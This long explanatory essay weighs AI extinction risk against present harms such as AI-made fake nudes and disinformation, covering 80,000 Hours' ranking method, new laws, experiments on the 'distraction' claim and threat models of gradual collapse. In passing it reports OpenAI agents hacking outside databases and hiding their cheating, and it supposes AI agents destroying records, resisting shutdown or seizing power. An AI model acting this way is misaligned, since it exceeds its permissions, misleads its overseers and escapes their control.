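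Genre and Parpais (2026) report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI early in the year, but only 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

Amodei replies that slow adoption only delays the disruption. His forecast of one to five years already allows for this delay, since he suspects that AI able to do most jobs will exist much sooner than five years from now. He also expects start-ups with few employees to take customers from established companies that are slow to change. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before strengthens his case that capability will advance quickly, but legal review may still delay a hospital's use of a better model.

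Slow institutions can also make the disruption worse. A company can stop recruiting graduates within a week, while a legislature may take years to reform taxes and unemployment insurance. In the best case, companies change slowly enough for governments to keep up, but that isn't guaranteed just because both are slow.

Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so figures from 2026 can't refute it. But employment of young Americans in exposed jobs fell by 11% in three and a half years, which is far short of the half of all entry-level office jobs he predicts will be displaced. A large fall in employment among experienced workers would be better evidence for his view than another year of weak graduate hiring, because experience has protected people so far.

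## Where would extra effort do the most good?

Someone can consider AI-made fake nudes a grave wrong and still spend her career on another problem because she thinks her work would do more good there. To rank problems this way, by marginal priority, she needs to know what other people already do about each one and whether more of it would help. A doctor can likewise think heart disease is worse than a rare infection but study the infection, because thousands of researchers already work on heart disease and almost nobody works on the infection.

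### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who rank problems by where extra effort would do the most good often multiply three factors from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, which the guide calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes into the problem. If a problem gets $1 million a year, another $1 million doubles the total, but if it gets $1 billion, the same sum adds only 0.1%.

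*against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the method, writes the factors as fractions. With the extra dollar added at the end, they look like this:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentage of the problem solved is at the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

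A much smaller problem can win if it is easier to solve. In this invented example, a donor has $1 million to give:

| | Larger problem | Smaller problem |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years saved by solving all of it | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 0.1% | 20% |
| Current spending | $100 million | $100 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 1% | 1% |
| Life-years saved by the extra $1 million | 100 | 200 |

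The smaller problem is a hundred times smaller, but the donor does twice as much good there. If the larger problem received only $10 million a year, her gift would increase the total by 10% and save 1,000 life-years, so she should give to the larger problem instead. (This assumes that a 1% increase achieves a hundredth of what doubling would.)

How broadly someone defines a problem can decide where it ranks. 80,000 Hours notes that fighting malaria looks better than improving global health because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Comparing "AI risk" with "getting undressing apps out of the two main app stores" would be similarly unfair, since the second is one promising project chosen from a much larger problem.

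A problem can also be neglected because it is hard to solve. Few researchers work directly on the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think ageing would be very hard to prevent. *against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how neglected a problem is. One reason to agree is that some work produces results only near the end. A campaign that persuades 45% of a parliament may change nothing, while a donor who funds the effort to persuade the last few members gets a law passed, even though many people were already working on the cause. 80,000 Hours replies that returns usually diminish, because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities.

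### The 80,000 Hours list

80,000 Hours uses these factors to rank problems for people choosing a career. In June 2025 it added the use of AI to seize power near the top of its list and expanded its coverage of more speculative dangers, including gradual disempowerment, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduces the ranking as it stood in January, from first to last: AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, a group of emerging challenges, great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

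Disinformation isn't on that list. 80,000 Hours covers it on a separate page, *Preventing the spread of false ideas on social media*, which has the rating "sometimes recommended". The page gives two main reasons for not rating it higher: social media companies, academics and journalists already pay it a lot of attention, and the evidence that social media makes people's beliefs less accurate is mixed. The page is exploratory by its own description and isn't specifically about AI.

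Intimate-image abuse isn't even among the lesser topics in 80,000 Hours' index from early 2025, which has entries for gun control and voting reform. The omission doesn't show that 80,000 Hours compared it with other problems and found it minor. Unemployment is missing from the main list too, and co-founder Benjamin Todd explains part of the reason in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. He thinks AI could have much stranger consequences than job losses, and that these could arrive well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk.

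80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ranking is wrong in some ways, and it explains how much the ranking depends on values and forecasts. Someone who gives no special weight to future generations or animals, but expects transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly still put AI and pandemics at the top because they threaten people alive now. Someone with the same values who rejects that forecast and the focus on catastrophes might put global health first.

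The organisation used to publish scores, which in 2016 implied that work on AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. It later dropped the scores. Arden Koehler, who was its website director, explained that the estimates hadn't really driven the staff's views and gave "a misleading sense of precision". She made the final decisions about the list herself, after surveying colleagues and outside advisers. Many of those advisers shared the organisation's values, so the list is better evidence of what people with those values conclude than of what an independent panel would.

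Someone who accepts the whole ranking needn't work on the top problem. Todd thinks an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one on a top problem. A lawyer who has spent ten years getting sexual images removed from the internet would probably do less good as a beginner in machine learning.

### Laws against fake nudes

Governments have done a lot about intimate-image abuse in a short time. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, certain sexual images of a person without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

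The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule. The FTC (2026) says it wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the deadline and opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. A day after the deadline, Newsroom America reported that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $53,088, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). One such fine is trivial for Meta, but a company that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million.

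In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024. A 2025 law made it a crime to create one or ask someone else to, and ministers brought that offence into force early in 2026, after the Grok scandal. The government had already announced in December 2025 that it would ban "nudify" tools. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, and in 2026 EU lawmakers also moved to ban nudify tools under the AI Act.

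### Does a law mean that a problem is well served?

The American law leaves large gaps. It covers a fake only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real picture and it shows certain kinds of nudity or sexual content. An ordinary swimsuit photo probably wouldn't qualify, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). The law therefore probably doesn't cover many of the pictures Grok made of women in bikinis, however humiliating they were.

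The removal rule also depends on the victim to find the picture, tell the platform where it is, and sign a request. If the platform does nothing for 48 hours, she can complain to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. Few victims may get that far, since children in UNICEF Innocenti's surveys hardly ever reported online sexual abuse to the authorities or a helpline. Because the rule covers websites, it also does little for a girl whose classmates send a fake directly from phone to phone.

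A ban on the tools would help earlier, but it is harder to write. Minnesota passed one, and xAI sued to block it. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, thinks people who use these apps deserve to be shunned, but he also thinks the Minnesota law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. He worries that it lets Elon Musk pose as a defender of free speech. If the courts agree that the law is unconstitutional, it will protect nobody and the legislature's effort will have been wasted.

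Counting the investigators, helpline staff and lawyers who make the laws work would measure neglectedness better than counting the laws. Such a count would be difficult, because police officers, content moderators and teachers all deal with image abuse alongside other duties.

A new law can make extra effort more worthwhile. Before May 2026, an American helpline worker who asked a website to remove a picture often had to rely on its owner's goodwill. Now she can point to a deadline and a fine. Intimate-image abuse has become less neglected but probably also more tractable, and for a charity that helps victims file removal requests, the gain in tractability could matter more.

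### How much effort goes into AI safety?

Todd cites a 2025 estimate that about 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers work full-time on AI safety worldwide. 80,000 Hours uses a broader definition and estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work to reduce AI's risks. Todd estimates that only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power.

He also thinks AI risks get less than 1% as much investment as global health. 80,000 Hours' guide to its framework puts global health spending at about $300 billion a year, which would mean less than $3 billion for AI risks, though the two figures come from different years and may not count the same things. Companies are certainly spending far more than that on making AI more capable.

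These counts leave out what the framework calls indirect effort, work that helps with a problem even though people do it for other reasons. AI companies have a commercial motive to make their systems obey instructions, because customers won't pay for an AI agent that deletes their files. Some of that work will also make it easier to control more powerful systems. The makers of undressing apps have no commercial motive to prevent abuse, because they make money from it.

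To see how the choice might look to one person, suppose she could either help victims of image abuse or do safety research. As a caseworker she gets images removed for 1,000 victims a year. If this spares each of them a loss of 0.1 healthy life-years, the figure in the earlier comparisons, she saves 100 life-years a year. As a researcher she joins 10,000 others who, over ten years, remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction between them. If she contributes an average share, her results depend mainly on how large the risk was to begin with:

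| What she believes | Life-years saved per year of research | Life-years saved per year of casework |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk 5%, abuse costs each victim 0.1 life-years | 1,600 | 100 |
| Extinction risk 0.12%, abuse costs each victim 0.1 life-years | 38 | 100 |
| Extinction risk 5%, abuse costs each victim 4 life-years | 1,600 | 4,000 |

The 5% is the median estimate of AI researchers, and the 0.12% is that of the sceptics in the 2023 exercise. The research figures count only people alive today, and "a hundredth of the risk" is a guess that nobody can check. The casework figures are generous, because removing a picture rarely undoes all the harm. Still, a person can easily hold beliefs that favour either job. Someone who accepts the first row can have a good reason not to work against the abuse themselves, even if they think it is terrible and admire the people who do.

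### What AI companies watch for

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and concentrated on abilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

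Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess for their most powerful models. OpenAI signed the code, so it agreed to assess a risk that it had just dropped from its own list.

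OpenAI's decision fits the evidence that fakes and chatbots have not yet had large effects on elections. But chatbots have changed people's opinions in experiments, which is a reason to keep measuring how well models persuade. Testing a model before release also costs little compared with training it. If one developer stops testing for persuasion, the problem becomes slightly more neglected, so outside researchers can do more good by working on it.

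Thresholds like OpenAI's can rarely cover intimate-image abuse, because it harms people one at a time and seldom kills them. Companies usually deal with it through ordinary user rules and filters on model output. Those can work well if a company enforces them, and the Grok scandal showed what can happen when one doesn't. The EU code mentions non-consensual intimate images only as an example of further risks to consider.

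### The quarrel over ControlAI's deepfake campaign

People who fear extinction have also argued about whether to campaign on deepfakes. ControlAI, which now lobbies lawmakers about extinction from superintelligence, once campaigned against deepfakes. In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's lobbying strategy, published an essay accusing much of the AI safety community of avoiding plain talk about extinction. He described the deepfake campaign as one of several short campaigns the group had run to get its funding started. Since those campaigns, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about superintelligence, and 112 had backed its call for binding regulation.

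One commenter was glad that ControlAI had moved on from deepfakes, because they thought campaigns on current issues often lead to dishonest scaremongering. Alfour denied that the deepfake campaign had misled anyone. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports work on AI risk, sided with the commenter. He thought the campaign's website made deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are, cherry-picked statistics and relied on mood instead of argument. He also suspected that the group was acting in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down. He wrote that without the risk of extinction, substantial AI regulation to address deepfakes would obviously fail a cost-benefit test.

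Alfour answered that the website was for the general public and that the detailed case was in a separate report. He thought even the website made real arguments, namely that deepfakes make fraud and identity theft easier, and that people use them to make pornography of others without consent, which most of the public finds abhorrent. Anyone can make one from a single photo or ten seconds of someone's voice, so people who aren't famous are vulnerable too. He asked how big a problem, in Habryka's view, the campaign had claimed deepfakes were. He also invited Habryka to set out the cost-benefit case, since he had never seen it and had probably spent more time on the subject.

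Alfour's own remark about funding lends some support to the charge of bad faith, but a group can raise money on a problem it also cares about. Neither man gave numbers for the costs and benefits. A rough calculation suggests they may have had different regulations in mind.

In a country with 50 million adults, the ten-country rate means about 1.1 million victims of AI-made intimate images. If each lost 0.1 life-years, they lost 110,000 in total. Todd notes that Britain's health service and many US agencies will pay over $30,000 for a year of healthy life, so preventing all that abuse would have been worth about $3.3 billion. A regulation that slowed AI use enough to shrink a $3 trillion economy by 0.1% would cost $3 billion every year, and Habryka would probably be right about a regulation like that. A 48-hour removal rule costs far less and could be worth its cost even if it prevented only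 a small part of the abuse.

If the average victim loses four life-years, the benefit rises to $132 billion and even some expensive regulations could be worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out fraud, which was part of ControlAI's case. Habryka's conclusion is therefore plausible for heavy regulation, but not obvious.

### Resilience

All these comparisons assume that effort goes to one harm at a time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI with human aims is only one. They say the most neglected is societal resilience, the ability of institutions and ordinary people to withstand damage and recover from it, and they want it to become central.

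The idea is older than their essay. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that many efforts to manage AI's risks try to control what developers build and who can use it, which becomes harder as more developers learn to build the same thing. The paper therefore looks for ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. In the case of the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, for instance, all three were possible without controlling voice-cloning software. Prosecuting the consultant might have deterred others from making similar calls, phone companies could have blocked calls from disguised numbers, and election officials could have quickly told voters that the message was false.

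Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* supports Kapoor and colleagues' claim that work on resilience is neglected. It argues that the institutions that have to absorb AI receive only a tiny fraction of what is spent on making it more capable. But much of the work on resilience happens indirectly, as hospitals pay for backup systems, banks for fraud detection and governments for emergency services, mostly without thinking about AI. The claim is therefore more convincing for work aimed specifically at AI than for resilience as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues also have an interest in the answer, since they have just founded a non-profit to study how society adapts to AI. However, people usually found organisations because they already think the work is neglected.

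"Resilience" is too broad to score with the framework, since doubling the effort could mean anything from training court clerks to stockpiling vaccines. Particular projects are easier to judge. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer from criminals, hostile governments and an AI system out of control, so its managers don't have to decide which of these is most likely. The same preparation does much less against extinction, which would leave no one to recover, though it might block one of the ways an AI system could kill people.

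## Do the priorities compete?

A person can put preventing extinction first and still want a school to help a student whose classmates made fake nudes of her. Many critics think the focus on extinction still takes attention and money that could have gone to people like her. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis.

### The case that extinction is a distraction

The argument resurfaced in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX soon called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that their sincerity hardly matters, because talk of extinction gives companies a convenient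 way to avoid addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how companies and governments use AI. They argue that present harms would keep ranking below existential risk because of the longtermist version of the expected-loss calculation, in which no harm to living people can ever match extinction.

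Müller and Spielkamp think the calculation guides where money and staff go. The foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

A larger expected loss doesn't determine where the next dollar should go. Nor does spending $336 million on safety research mean that victims of present harms would otherwise have received the money. Open Philanthropy also gave heavily to global health and farm animal welfare, so much of it might have gone to those causes instead.

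Talk of extinction could distract from present harms in three ways. The public might worry less about those harms, politicians might devote hearings and bills to extinction instead, and donors, companies and researchers might shift money and staff. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, voters could be as angry as ever about fake nudes while the one committee able to act spends its year on superintelligence.

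### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The best evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

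The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

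Participants then judged three things: whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the average answers:

| What participants judged | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
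| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, three or four of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, on average.

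The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, without making them think it was less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first experiment, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm too, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes people more wary of AI in general.

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where reading about catastrophe lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42. That fall narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment. The larger third experiment found a small rise instead. Its published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, though a smaller one is still possible.

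In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They named bias, misinformation and job losses among their main concerns, but the article gives no separate result for intimate-image abuse. They also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally. Someone who puts extinction first would find that very strange, since participants were rating each outcome as if it had already happened. The similar ratings may be another case of scope neglect, or of a scale that stops at ten.

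The article's title is a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Why the experiments can't settle the rest

The participants could raise both ratings at once because raising one didn't require lowering the other. A parliamentary committee with time for only ten hearings can't add one on extinction without dropping another. A foundation with $10 million faces the same constraint. They would still have to choose even if every voter worried more about both harms.

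Asking people to rank harms would test this more directly, because one harm can move up only if another moves down. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two experiments, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. The experiments also measured reactions to reading five headlines once. Someone who has read about extinction every week for three years may react differently, perhaps by getting bored with all news about AI.

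Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of extinction forecasts, once accepted the distraction argument. When the study came out, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He changed it because he thought the campaigns for AI safety and AI ethics had often helped each other politically, even though the people in them were mostly unwilling to work together.

### Politicians, money and staff

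In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) identified four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment in AI, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion to the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would harm work on present problems.

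Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this growth better, and also explains why more people began to fear extinction. They point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, usually by playing down the dangers of their products.

Warnings about extinction have not stopped politicians from acting on deepfakes and disinformation. President Biden's 2023 order on AI came five months after that year's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and it covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Congress made it a crime to publish fake nudes less than two years after the statement, while people who want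 binding rules on superintelligence are still campaigning for them.

Britain's 2023 AI safety summit is a better example for the critics, because it concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues compare it to a climate summit that discusses global warming instead of local air pollution, since countries need each other's help more with global warming. The comparison is reasonable, but fake nudes also cross borders when a website in one country hosts pictures of a woman in another. Some British politicians resisted the emphasis on extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from problems such as disinformation and child sexual exploitation material.

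Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an earlier review of the months after the risk of extinction from AI became major news in spring 2023. Google searches for most topics and people in AI ethics held steady or rose. An attempt to separate the effect of extinction news from that of general excitement about AI mostly showed no clear effect in either direction, though the news seemed to reduce interest in copyright.

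Grants didn't stop either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled.

This evidence counts against a large and immediate loss, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Interest in almost everything about AI grew after ChatGPT's release, and work on present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. A foundation's August grant may also reflect decisions made before the spring. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though most of its examples are easy to confirm.

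Competition for staff is the hardest to dismiss, because a talented engineer who spends ten years on controlling superintelligence can't spend them on detecting fake nudes. Victims lose her help if she would otherwise have joined a team that removes abuse images, but not if she would have designed advertisements. A survey of the jobs that safety researchers turned down would help to show which case is more common.

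### After September 2026

The surge of attention that followed Coxon's resignation was a new chance to check whether extinction warnings distract from other concerns about AI. In The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, a critic of those warnings welcomed the fact that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation as a result. A bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled in Congress, but states and cities were taking new action. The critic also thought, however, that talking about what AI might decide to do on its own reduces discussion of what its makers are choosing to do now.

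News coverage gives the critics more support. Prospect complains that journalists treated people inside the industry as the natural experts, and either ignored critics or gave them a small slot as sceptics. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered with a stunned "Wow". If that was typical, viewers would have learned little about the case for a lower estimate. But the programme might otherwise have covered a war or an election rather than fake nudes.

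At least one important investigation of image abuse outlasted the surge, since Ofcom was still publishing updates on X and Grok in October. A proper test would compare the number of hearings, investigations and news reports about image abuse and disinformation before and after September, both in countries where the extinction story was big news and in countries where it wasn't. Until someone does that, the evidence from the surge is mostly commentary by people who already had a view.

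### Do present harms make catastrophe more likely?

The priorities would compete much less if present harms made an existential catastrophe more likely, because reducing those harms would then also reduce existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) look for such connections in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which wouldn't destroy humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to prevent. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead the countries involved to build and use worse weapons.

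Their main explanation of how disinformation adds to existential risk begins with social media. Platforms use AI to choose posts that keep people looking, and angry or false posts often do this well. Users become more polarised and trust institutions less. Politicians then refuse to compromise, so laws against major dangers fail. In a pandemic, people who distrust the government may also refuse vaccines and ignore quarantine, which lets a containable virus spread.

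False claims about vaccines spread widely online during the Covid-19 pandemic, which supports the middle of this chain. But Covid was not an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't show whether distrust could turn a much deadlier pandemic into one. The AI in this argument also mostly selects posts rather than writing them, so removing every AI-made fake would leave much of the chain intact.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of the routes they identified from AI to existential risk. They tentatively concluded that rivalry between countries mattered most, because it could increase the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and badly controlled AI. They call any such comparison speculative because the diagram has no numbers.

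### A polycrisis

The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks what would happen if many harms arrived together. In his argument, AI causes several separate harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons. These harms make one another worse, and together they cause an existential catastrophe or become one.

Good evidence supports parts of the first step. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million in 2017 without the use of modern AI. Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

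The second step depends on harms weakening a society's ability to deal with other harms. He gives four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the government.
- Officials and hospitals are so busy with one emergency that they can't handle the next.
- Rich people with private hospitals and gated homes barely notice the damage and don't press for action.
- False information stops people from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

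The second is the easiest to believe, because Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. The fourth requires disinformation to have a much larger effect than researchers have found so far.

In the last step, a weakened society falls in one of three ways. A few people or countries could use AI to take lasting control. People could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody is in charge, much as in gradual disempowerment. Or an AI system could seize power, which would be easier if people had already given it control of companies and weapons and could no longer agree on how to respond. Bales calls these final links speculative. He also left out most of the ways AI could help, such as by improving defences against hackers, because he wanted to describe how things could go badly wrong. His argument therefore gives a reason to investigate the danger but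 doesn't estimate how large it is.

### Slow accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until it permanently collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

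One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and that Covid showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. Economies recovered from Covid, and the survivors of a much worse disaster would still have books, tools and farmland.

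The three arguments share most of their links, and the evidence gets weaker further along the chain:

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI makes false content cheaper to produce | Strong |
| False content changes many votes or destroys trust | Little sign of large effects on votes; long-term effects on trust unknown |
| Distrust weakens the response to an emergency | Some support from Covid |
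| A weakened response makes a catastrophe permanent | Conjecture |

Even a weak connection between disinformation and extinction could matter a great deal to someone who puts extinction first. Suppose disinformation raises the risk of extinction from 5% to 5.1%. Among people alive today, the extra expected loss is 320 million life-years (0.001 × 320 billion). That is 80 times the loss in the earlier example of fakes that put a worse government in power. The 0.1-point increase is invented, and nobody knows whether the real figure is larger or close to zero. But someone who takes small changes in extinction risk seriously can't ignore this one just because disinformation causes it.

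The same case is much harder to make for intimate-image abuse, which has no place in any of the three chains. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social harms have existential implications. Conceivably, a criminal might use a fake nude to blackmail an engineer who controls access to a dangerous system, or the abuse might drive so many women out of politics that governments make worse decisions. But the first route would require an unlikely combination of victim and criminal, and the second would still need all the later links in the table. Victims of image abuse have a strong claim to help whether or not the abuse adds to existential risk.

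### Remedies that help with both

Some rules would reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction, and the clearest example is testing before release. Testers can give an image generator ordinary photos of clothed adults and see whether it will undress them. They can also check whether a language model will help someone make a virus or resist being shut down. A model that passes one test could easily fail the others, so somebody has to pay for each. But all the tests depend on testers having access to the model and someone having the power to delay its release. A law that provides both for one kind of harm makes it easier to test for the others.

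Liability would make companies pay for damage their products cause. If a woman could sue the maker of an undressing app used on her photo, the maker would have a financial reason to block such requests. A hospital could sue over an AI agent that destroyed its records. Liability can't deter extinction in the same way, since nobody would be left to sue, and no company could pay for even a small part of the loss. It could still help indirectly, because a company that fears lawsuits over an agent that ignores instructions has a reason to fix the problem before building a more powerful agent.

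Incident reporting would require companies to tell a regulator when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. Nobody could learn from extinction afterwards, so reports of near misses are especially valuable. When OpenAI's agents hacked into outside databases and hid their cheating, other companies could check their own systems for the same behaviour only if they knew about the incident. Reports of image abuse could similarly show that the same wording gets past several products' filters. Kasirzadeh suggests that separate bodies watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when looking for risks to the whole banking system.

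### When the remedies conflict

Other remedies help with one harm and do little for another. Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the distraction argument but accept that some choices are real trade-offs. A company with only one research team would have to choose between removing biased and abusive material from a model's training data and working to stop a far more capable system from pursuing its own goals. Cleaning the data could make the model less likely to insult people or produce sexual images, but might do nothing to control the more capable system.

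Some remedies for one danger could make another worse. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. A government might go further and allow only a few companies to build the most powerful systems, because a few would be easier to monitor than hundreds. But those companies would gain enormous power, and Bales thinks extreme concentration of power could become an existential catastrophe.

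Letting anyone download powerful AI models spreads power more widely and allows outside researchers to inspect the models. It also allows users to remove the filters, whether to make sexual images of a colleague or to get help with a biological weapon. Someone who works against image abuse and someone who fears engineered pandemics may therefore both favour restrictions on downloads, while someone who fears a dictatorship may oppose them.

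Scanning private messages would help find fake nudes that classmates send one another, but a government could also use it to find its critics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count AI surveillance among the things that could make a repressive regime permanent, so a measure meant to protect teenagers could add to an existential risk.

A pause in training more powerful models would give safety researchers more time and might delay some job losses. It would do much less about present abuse, because the apps that create fake nudes from people's photographs run on existing models, which people could keep using.
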